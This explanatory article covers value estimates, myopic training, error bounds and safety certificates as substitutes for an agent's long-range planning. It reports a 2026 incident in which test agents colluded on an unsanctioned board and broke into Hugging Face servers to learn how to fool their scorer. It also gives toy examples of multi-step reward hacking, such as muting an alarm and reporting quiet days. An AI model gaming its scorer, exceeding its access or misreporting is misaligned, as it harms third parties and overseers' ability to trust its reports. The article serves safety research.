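# Trustworthy substitutes for an AI agent's long-range planning: ways to estimate long-run value and how to judge them

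## What a long-horizon value function is, and why an agent's own planning may not be trusted

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a value function takes a situation or an action and gives one number, the total reward an agent can expect from then on. A chess player does something similar when they glance at a board and judge that White is winning without working out the remaining forty moves.

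Value functions have become a topic in AI safety because an agent that works out distant consequences for itself can find strategies that score well but that no person can check. One remedy is to let the agent look only a short way ahead and give it an estimate of long-run value beyond that point, from a source that people have better reason to trust, such as an experienced supervisor or a mathematical proof. It is far from obvious that such sources always deserve more trust than the agent's own planning, and the evidence differs a good deal between them.

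### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* (the situation, as far as it matters for the task), takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number) and arrives in a new state. "Markov" means that the current state and action are assumed to contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail if the state is poorly designed or the agent sees only part of it. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

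The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and with γ = 0 only the present one counts. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a technical reason for discounting: in a task that never ends, the return could be infinite, and a γ below 1 keeps it finite. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count at all.

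Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the value function is an average. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes two versions. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy π. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows π afterwards. Since the return is just the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step, the value function obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

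$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

The value of a situation is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that step leads to. The same equation holds for the best possible policy, except that it takes the maximum over actions instead of using the policy's own choice.

### Planning by search and planning by training

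Direct planning means choosing actions by working out their distant consequences. The obvious form is explicit search, in which the agent uses a model of how the world responds to try out sequences of actions, adds up the rewards of each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* explains that when the model is known, learning becomes a planning problem that dynamic programming can solve. In a task of fixed length, dynamic programming starts from the last step and uses the Bellman equation to carry values back to the present one step at a time.

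An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning over whole episodes (complete attempts at a task) needs no model and might not visibly look ahead. Training makes the actions that led up to a high total reward more likely, including those that earned nothing at the time. After enough episodes, a preparatory move on the first day has received credit for a reward on the fourth. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, describes this as implicit planning, in which training approximately solves the dynamic programming problem for the full episode. A trained policy can therefore carry out a long plan that was never written down.

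The Bellman equation also offers a way to stop early. An agent can add up the rewards of the next $n$ steps and put an estimate $\hat V$ in place of everything after them:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^{n}\,\hat V(s_{t+n})$$

If $\hat V$ equals the value function of the best policy, this short search picks the same action as a search to the end. Chess programs have long used this method because no computer can search a whole game. If $\hat V$ differs from the true value function, the agent's choices depend on whoever or whatever supplied the estimate. With $n = 1$, all the foresight comes from the estimate. Myopic optimization applies the same idea to training by reinforcing an action only with the reward for that step, or for a few steps.

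### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Even a correct calculation of future reward may need replacing, because the reward may be the wrong one. The designers want the intended value, but the training signal counts the measured reward, which is usually close to it but not the same. Farquhar and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that an agent achieves high reward in a way the designer would not want if the designer understood it.

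They divide reward hacking into single-step and multi-step kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what he would like to hear and he gives it a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for the high return, and neither is enough alone. In their toy example, an agent on a grid should push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, it can then earn reward for getting both blocks into the hole.

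The multi-step kind can be much harder to catch, because there are more possible sequences than single actions and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Training may also lead the agent into situations people do not understand. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that the first moves away from normal behaviour look odd but not terrible, and that once the agent reaches such situations, people rely on the numerical reward because they have little else to go on.

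Long-range planning is not bad in itself. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move could be trusted in hindsight because the reward in Go is exactly right, since winning is the goal. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy could be a discovery or an exploit, and they argue that people cannot in general tell which. They also concede that an agent that learns only what an overseer can appreciate will probably never find a move like Move 37.

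### An alarm and a fault

In an invented example, an agent looks after a machine whose alarm has started to sound. The agent files a report at the end of each day, and reporting a day without alarms (a quiet day) earns a measured reward of 1. On the first day, the agent can repair the fault, which keeps the alarm sounding through the second day. Or it can mute the alarm, with a penalty of 0.1 for opening the control panel, and report quiet days while the fault gets worse. Future rewards are not discounted.

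| Measured reward | Today | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mute the alarm | −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |

The owner wants a working machine, and by that standard muting the alarm has negative value, because the fault goes on to do serious damage. Muting is also a multi-step hack as defined above, since it loses 0.1 on its own and the report on day 2 earns its point only because the alarm is muted.

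A planner that counts the reward from all four days mutes the alarm. Whole-episode training also pushes an agent toward muting once it has tried it a few times. Discounting later rewards more heavily hardly helps, because days 3 and 4 give the same reward either way. With a discount factor γ, muting yields γ − 0.1 more total discounted reward, so it remains the better choice for every γ above 0.1.

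Counting only today's reward removes the reason to mute, but it also removes the reason to repair, since ignoring the fault also earns 0 today. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, makes the general point that naive short-sighted training might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. The mitigation it describes is to reward the agent, when it acts, with approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

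| How the agent scores an action | Repair | Mute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward over all four days | 2 | 2.9 | Mute |
| Today's reward only | 0 | −0.1 | Repair, tied with doing nothing |
| Today's reward plus the overseer's estimate (+2, −3) | 2 | −3.1 | Repair |
| Today's reward plus predicted quiet days (+2, +3) | 2 | 2.9 | Mute |

In the third row the overseer knows what an alarm is for, but she doesn't have to get the −3 right. Any estimate for muting below 2.1 leads to the same choice, so an overseer who had no idea what the agent was doing and answered zero would also prevent the hack. Lindner expects roughly this in practice, because the preparatory steps of a hack tend to look strange, and a person has no particular reason to reward a step that looks strange.

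The last row keeps the short horizon and changes only the source of the estimate. The estimate correctly predicts quiet days, and the agent mutes the alarm. This follows from the Bellman equation, because an exact estimate of future measured reward gives the same totals as the full planner. A short horizon therefore gives no protection if the estimate includes the same distant rewards.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

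Until recently, most examples of multi-step reward hacking came from toy settings like the camera grid. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, the flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

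METR concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". The agents had worked out how to compute the flags within hours, but they had mistakenly concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. So they looked for information on how the scorer worked, in order to fool it.

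The figures behind this come from an AI system that METR used to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. It tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other runs, with overlap allowed. It classified the scorer as the primary motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR adds that it had no time to inspect these classifications in detail and that the two motives were often ambiguous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Both accounts could arise from the same events, since most of the agents were tagged with both interests.

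The incident fits the worry about long plans quite well. Agents found exposed credentials, uploaded a malicious dataset and gained control of servers, and none of these steps earned anything by itself. Even afterwards, it was hard to check what the agents had done, because METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

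Two details weaken the case as evidence for any particular remedy. First, OpenAI reports that the agents did not improve their score, because OpenAI's version of the grader never made the check they were trying to defeat. Second, the role of training remains uncertain, and nobody has shown that a shorter training horizon would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI found rising rates of similar cheating in a training run that contributed to the model, and says that the training reinforced this behaviour and may have contributed to what followed. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

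### Four meanings of "trusted more"

When people call one estimate more trustworthy than another, they may mean any of four properties, and an estimate can have one without the others.

The simplest is accuracy, meaning that the estimate comes close to the total that actually follows. Accuracy depends on which total is meant. The prediction of quiet days matched the measured reward exactly but was useless as a guide to the state of the machine. An agent's own planning can also be inaccurate without any hacking, when small errors in its model of the world accumulate over a long calculation.

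An estimate that is accurate on ordinary behaviour may stop being accurate once an agent optimizes against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens. Early in training, high scores go together with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The maintenance agent's overseer faces the same danger. She can give muting a −3 only if she recognizes it, and an agent that earns reward from her estimates gains by describing it as "alarm condition cleared". Filan raised a related objection with Lindner, that approval depends on a future the overseer imagines, which she can misjudge as easily as a real one.

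Long-range estimates are also hard to check before the agent acts. A claim about the next ten years can't be fully tested until those years have passed. Some estimates can be tested earlier, for example because they rest on conditions that hold or fail at every step, or because their source has a record on shorter questions of the same kind.

Finally, people may understand why the estimate is high or low. This is separate from accuracy. Move 37 was good, but for a while the best players in the world could not see why. Understanding matters most when people distrust the reward, because they then need another way to tell a discovery from an exploit.

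Several fields offer candidates for a better estimate. An overseer can express a judgement as approval. A simulated outcome is the result a person or a program gets by completing the task in a simulator, and that result serves as the estimate. A learned critic is a model that predicts future reward and helps to train or steer an agent; *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) uses "critic" as another name for the value function. Forecasts can come from a research team or from a prediction market, in which traders bet on an outcome, and Farquhar and colleagues count both among the possible sources of approval. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a distant outcome. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, although patients care about survival. A certificate is a function with conditions that someone can check step by step.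 If the conditions hold, the function proves a claim about the whole future, such as that a machine will never overheat.

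## Mathematical results: when a value estimate is more accurate than planning further ahead

An agent that stops its search early is exposed to errors in whatever value estimate it uses from there, while searching further exposes it to errors in its own model of the world. Theorems in reinforcement learning put bounds on both kinds of error, so one can work out when the estimate is more accurate than further search. These theorems all take the reward as given, which limits how useful they are for studying reward hacking.

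### The cost of an imperfect estimate

In the simplest case, the agent has a correct model of the world and an estimate $\hat V$ that is always within $e$ of $V^*$, the value function of the best policy. Before every action, the agent runs a short search of $h$ steps and uses $\hat V$ to estimate the value of the states where the search ends.

The estimate enters a plan's score with the weight $\gamma^h$, because it refers to a situation $h$ steps away. The score of each action is therefore wrong by at most $\gamma^h e$. In the worst case the best action looks worse than it is by that amount and an inferior action looks better by the same amount, so a single choice can cost up to $2\gamma^h e$. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every later step too. With discounting, the mistakes add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ times the cost of one:

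$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

The $h = 1$ case of this result is an older one by Singh and Yee, which *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) restates. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) sets out the two facts that extend it to longer searches. First, an $h$-step search picks the same action as a one-step search whose value estimate has already been updated $h-1$ times with the Bellman equation. Second, each update multiplies the estimate's largest error by at most γ.

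For γ = 0.95 and $e$ = 1, the loss is at most 38 if the agent looks one step ahead, 24 if it looks ten steps ahead and 3 if it looks fifty. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 20, so the bounds of 38 and 24 are uninformative. The bound first drops below 20 when the agent looks 14 steps ahead.

Actual losses can be far smaller than the bounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a small problem in which an owner keeps or replaces an engine, with γ = 0.9. The example uses a deliberately poor estimate, the value of choosing at random, which is off by up to 4.0. The one-step bound on the loss is 72.1, while the actual loss is 2.3. That loss is still large for this problem, because the best policy is worth 4.3 in the state where the loss occurs, so the agent gets less than half of the possible value. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That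 Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* looks for features of the rewards and transitions that keep the loss from a short horizon small when the model is accurate.

The guarantee gets much weaker when an agent keeps retraining the estimate on its own improved behaviour. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on robot control, quotes the bound for such a loop. In the long run the loss can reach $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the estimate's error, which for γ = 0.95 and an error of 1 is 760 instead of 38. (The error here is the distance from the value of the agent's current policy, not of the best one.)

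### Errors in the model

An agent usually has to learn its model from data or make do with a simplified one. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits the resulting error in value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most $\epsilon_R$ and its probabilities for the next state by at most $\epsilon_T$, where $\epsilon_T$ adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because that 1% is missing in one place and surplus in another. Then the value of any policy in the model differs from its true value by at most

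$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount factor γ. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the limit on value error from inaccurate transitions grows with the square of the effective horizon, while reward errors do much less damage. Transition errors matter more because an early mistake in a simulated future affects everything the model predicts after it. If the model puts 1% of the transition probability in the wrong place and its rewards are correct, the value estimate can be off by at most 3.8 out of a possible 20 at γ = 0.95, and by at most 99 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

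Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates. It counts a fresh 1% at every step, even for simulated futures that have long since parted from the real one. They instead track how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. For a 1% error, that means 90% after ten steps and 61% after fifty. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

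In the two examples, the bound is 3.2 instead of 3.8, and 50 instead of 99. The paper also constructs a pair of tasks where the error equals the bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. An agent that follows the best policy for the wrong model loses at most twice the bound.

The lookahead bound and the simulation lemma combine quite neatly. Suppose the agent searches $h$ steps in a wrong model and then uses the estimate. Each further step of search multiplies the error already in the score by γ and adds the model's error for one step. If $M$ is the simulation lemma's limit for planning all the way to the end, the score of an action is wrong by at most

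$$\gamma^h e + (1-\gamma^h)\,M$$

This is a weighted average of the estimate's error and the planner's error. Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound that uses the same quantities, plus a term for searches that miss the best plan. The table gives the worst-case error for γ = 0.95 and the 1% model error from above, which make $M$ = 3.8.

| Steps of search | Estimate off by at most 1 | Estimate off by at most 10 |
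|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| To the end | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Each further step of search makes the guarantee worse if $e$ is smaller than $M$ and better if $e$ is larger. So when the error per step is constant, no intermediate horizon gives a better guarantee than both the shortest and the longest.

In practice, a model tends to be more accurate close to the situations in its training data, and long plans lead away from them. The same arithmetic gives a stopping rule. One more step of search improves the guarantee if the model's error for that step is below $(1-\gamma)e$, where $e$ is the value estimate's error. At γ = 0.95, this threshold is a twentieth of $e$. If the model's error is below the threshold for the first few steps but above it for later ones, an intermediate horizon is best.

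### Short simulations from real situations

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), by Janner and colleagues, studies this question for agents that train on simulated experience. The agent runs short simulations, called rollouts, from situations it has actually encountered. The researchers acknowledge that although one can prove that such a method keeps improving the policy, the proof gives no particular reason to use a model at all. Their analysis supported short rollouts only after they measured how well learned models predict outside their training data and included a linear approximation of this. In their experiments, even single-step rollouts brought large benefits.

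Janner and colleagues set the rollout length by how far training has progressed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) argues that a single length for all situations ignores local differences in the model's accuracy. Its method identifies the region where the model is accurate enough and continues each rollout until it leaves that region. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) tested different lengths on simulated robots that must adapt to changing tasks. One-step rollouts mostly did best, longer ones tended to lower performance, and simulating everything from the start did much worse.

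An agent can also estimate value without simulation. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares two ways for an agent to choose between candidate actions when the final reward lies between 0 and 1. It can simulate $H$ steps and score the result, with an error of at most $H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}} + \varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$, or it can use a model that predicts the final reward directly, with a single error $\varepsilon_w$. In both cases, the chosen action's reward is at most twice the error below that of the best candidate. If a simulator errs by 0.02 per step over 30 steps, a direct prediction could be off by 0.6 and still have as good a guarantee. This comparison doesn't establish how large $\varepsilon_w$ is, and a predictor with little experience of distant outcomes could easily be off by more than 0.6.

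### Planning horizon and the amount of data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give overfitting as another reason for shorter plans. With rewards fixed, they count the policies that would be best under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the count is normally one, since the agent just takes the highest immediate reward. The count never falls as γ rises, and in a task with ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses from a larger set, and with little data it is more likely to choose a policy that looks good by accident.

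Their main theorem puts a number on this. Let $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon the agent plans with and $N_{\text{true}}$ the one by which its performance counts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has seen $n$ samples of every action in every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is no more than

$$(N_{\text{true}} - N) + 2N^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

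where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could be best. The part in parentheses is the price of ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The remainder is the price of trusting a model built from limited data, and it grows at least with the square of $N$. For ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, with $|\Pi|$ at its maximum of 1,024, the best horizon is about 3 steps with 1,000 samples and about 10 steps with 10,000. These are very large samples for such a small task, so the theorem is better as an explanation than as a recipe.

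The experiments needed far less data to show the effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The agent built its model from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten random steps each. The discount factor that gave the best results averaged below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and within nearly all of the individual tasks.

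They found the same pattern in a search program that had an exact model but had time to sample only a limited number of futures. Searching to an intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. They also tried choosing the horizon by cross-validation, which uses one part of the data to produce a policy and another part to score it. With the data split into three parts, this came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size.

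These short-sighted agents ignored most of the distant future and used no estimate of its value. With little data, they still did better than agents that planned with the true horizon. Adding even a rough outside estimate might improve their results, although the experiments did not test one.

### The optimizer's curse

The lookahead bound and the simulation lemma use the largest error anywhere. This caution makes sense even if most estimates are nearly right, because an agent takes the action with the highest score, and an overestimated option is more likely to have the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, a decision maker compares three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a normal error of standard deviation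 1. The highest of the three estimates is still 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that much.

The expected exaggeration grows with the number of options. It is about 1.5 for the best-looking of 10 equally good options, about 2.5 for the best-looking of 100 and about 3.2 for the best-looking of 1,000. Planning further ahead adds options very quickly. With two actions per step, there are 1,024 ten-step plans and about a million twenty-step plans. With twenty steps, the expected exaggeration is nearly 4.9.

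Real searches should do better than this, because plans that begin with the same steps share many of their errors. The curse also weakens when the options truly differ in value, because luck is then less likely to decide which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm this weakening in a correction to their simulated results. Still, a low average error is weak evidence that an estimate is good enough for an agent to maximize, because the error that matters is the error on the options the agent chooses.

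Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The decision maker starts from a prior belief about how good such options usually are and moves each estimate toward it, moving noisier estimates further. Suppose options are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Plan A has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and plan B has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The correction multiplies A's estimate by 1/(1 + 4), giving 0.6, and B's by 1/(1 + 0.25), giving 1.6, so the decision maker chooses B instead of A. If both estimates were equally noisy, the correction would remove the disappointment but leave the order unchanged.

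### Pessimistic estimates

Pessimistic value estimates build the same scepticism into training. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. If it overestimates an action that is missing from the records, no experience will correct it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the training objective to lower the values of actions outside the data and raise the values of actions in it. The paper proves that, if the policy changes slowly enough, the agent's estimate of its policy's value is a lower bound on the true value, so the policy should perform at least as well as estimated.

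The price is that the agent undervalues anything unusual. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the size of the underestimate, which apart from the penalty's weight is

$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s) - \pi_\beta(a|s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is how often the people or programs that produced the data took it. If the agent always takes one action, and that action makes up half of the data for the state, the sum is 1. The sum rises to 9 if the action makes up 10% of the data, and to 99 if it makes up 1%. With data from human games, a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would get a heavy penalty just because people rarely play it.

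The same paper mixed records of expert and random behaviour for two simulated walking robots. Conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random behaviour grew, presumably because the penalty also keeps the agent close to that behaviour. The paper's own method subtracts part of the penalty, up to a set limit, and its estimate is still provably a lower bound.

Sikchi and colleagues apply pessimism to the search itself. Their agent scores each plan with several models, takes the average, and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. A plan whose scores vary more therefore needs a higher average to be chosen. This penalty guards against model errors only to the extent that the models make different ones, since an error they all share doesn't increase the standard deviation.

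### Estimates as advice and as replacement

An estimate can guide an agent without taking over from its long-range planning. Designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds the following reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

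$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode these rewards cancel out, because the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it. If Φ is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every plan. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains the converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best without further assumptions about the task.

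Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the shaping rewards learns in the same way as an agent whose value estimates start out at the potential. This kind of influence is therefore weak, because the potential is only a first guess that the agent's experience then overwrites.

In the alarm example, suppose the potential is the overseer's estimate: +2 after the agent repairs the fault, −3 after it mutes the alarm, and 0 at the start and end. An agent that counts only the first day repairs the fault, as before. An agent that counts all four days later regains the 3 points if it mutes the alarm and loses the 2 if it repairs the fault. Its totals are therefore the same as without the overseer, 2.9 for muting and 2 for repairing, so it mutes the alarm. The overseer's estimates change the agent's choice only if the agent also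 stops counting distant rewards itself.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Cheng and colleagues, uses a single setting λ, between 0 and 1, to cover the range between treating a value estimate as advice and letting it replace long-range planning. The agent gets $(1-\lambda)\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state as extra reward, and its discount factor falls from γ to λγ. With λ = 1, the agent ignores the estimate and plans over its full horizon. With λ = 0, it considers only the immediate reward and the estimate. As λ falls, errors in the estimate matter more and errors in long-range planning matter less.

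### The assumption that the reward is right

All these results measure error against the value function of the measured reward. By that standard, the overseer's estimate of −3 for muting the alarm is off by 6, and the prediction of +3, which makes the agent mute it, has no error. Pessimism doesn't help once the records contain enough examples of muting, because the high measured reward is then well supported by the data.

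One could treat the measured reward as a faulty model of the intended value and apply the simulation lemma, whose term for wrong rewards, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest error in any state. At γ = 0.95, a reward that is off by 0.01 everywhere changes a policy's value by at most 0.2, but a reward that is off by 1 in just a few states can change it by 20 if the agent can stay in them, and a capable planner will tend to find those states.

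## Formal proof: value functions that can be checked step by step

Certificates don't use the reward. Someone first states a property, for example that a machine never gets hotter than 90 °C, and then looks for a certificate that proves it. Like a reward, the stated property can be wrong, but people can at least read it before the agent acts.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Suppose a machine's temperature moves halfway towards 60 °C every minute, and disturbances then raise or lower it by up to 5 degrees. If the machine is at 70 °C or below now, the move brings it to 65 °C or below, and the disturbances can then raise it to at most 70 °C. The same argument applies to every later minute, so a machine that starts at or below 70 °C never gets hotter than 70 °C. A simulation of a million minutes would be weaker evidence, because it covers only the disturbances that occurred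 in it.

The temperature here is a *barrier certificate*, a function that is at or below some level in every starting state, is above that level in every unsafe state, and cannot cross the level in a single step.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles at a resting point. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions. The function must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every path the system can take. If no path leaves the region where these conditions hold, every path that starts there ends at the resting point. Without disturbances, the gap between the machine's temperature and 60 °C is such a function, because it halves every minute.

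### The random case

Many real disturbances have no fixed limit, so no temperature can be ruled out completely, and a certificate can only limit the probability of an accident. Suppose a function $V$ of the state is never negative, starts at 1, never rises in expectation from one step to the next, and is at least 100 in every unsafe state. Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

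The proof is short. Follow $V$ over time, and freeze its value as soon as it reaches 100 or more. The frozen version still never rises in expectation, so its average after $t$ steps is at most 1. It is also never negative, so the runs that have reached 100 contribute at least 100 times their probability to that average:

$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{frozen } V \text{ after } t \text{ steps}] \;\ge\; 100 \cdot \Pr(V \text{ has reached } 100 \text{ by step } t)$$

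The probability is therefore at most 1/100. Since this holds for every $t$, however large, it also holds for the whole future.

The bound can be close to the exact probability. For example, suppose a coolant leak doubles each day with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. Its expected size stays the same, since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so its size can serve as $V$. To reach 100 times its present size, the leak needs seven more doublings than halvings. The exact chance that this ever happens is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

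The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is a value function for a reward of 1, received once, on entering such a state. Calculating it exactly requires solving the Bellman equation, but the certificate $V$ only has to satisfy an inequality for $V/100$ to be an upper bound on the true value. People can therefore get a candidate certificate from any source, even an unreliable one, and then check the inequality to decide whether to trust it.

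### Reaching a goal as well as avoiding harm

A system that does nothing may be perfectly safe and also useless. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate that covers both concerns. It proves that, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state first. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale, after the term in probability theory for a process that never rises in expectation. It has to meet four conditions:

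- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state, which is 100 for $p$ = 0.99.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, one step lowers it in expectation by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

The last condition ensures progress, because a function that starts at 1 and cannot go below zero cannot keep decreasing by $\varepsilon$ forever. The expected number of steps before the system reaches the target or the danger level is at most $1/\varepsilon$. With no target and $\varepsilon$ = 0, the conditions reduce to those of an older certificate, the stochastic barrier function, which proves only that the system stays safe.

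### The learner and the verifier

Engineers long designed such functions by hand or restricted them to polynomials so that standard optimization could find them. Žikelić and colleagues use neural networks for both the policy and the certificate. Their method alternates between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains both networks to satisfy the conditions on a set of sample states. The verifier then searches for states that break a condition and returns any it finds to the learner as counterexamples. The loop repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

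The verifier has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many checks, so it checks a grid of points in the state space and requires the condition to hold with a safety margin at each one. If the quantities involved change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, a margin of τ$K$ at the grid points guarantees that the condition also holds between them. Steeper functions have a larger $K$, so they need a finer grid to keep the required margin small.

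Within a three-hour limit, the loop proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. A simpler method, which first proved that the system reaches its target and then considered safety, proved 83.4% for the two-dimensional system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and produced no result for the obstacle task.

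Žikelić and colleagues also started from badly trained policies. All three attempts failed when they trained only the certificate. When the loop could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% for the simple system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. The search for a proof can therefore improve the agent if the agent is already fairly good.

Very high probabilities are hard to prove because they require an extremely steep $V$. To prove 99.9999%, $V$ has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the logarithm of $V$ instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. Together with better estimates of how steep a network is, this allowed them to verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

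### Proofs about computer chips

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to digital hardware, where a state is a pattern of bits. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and then empties. The designers want to know that it will always become full again.

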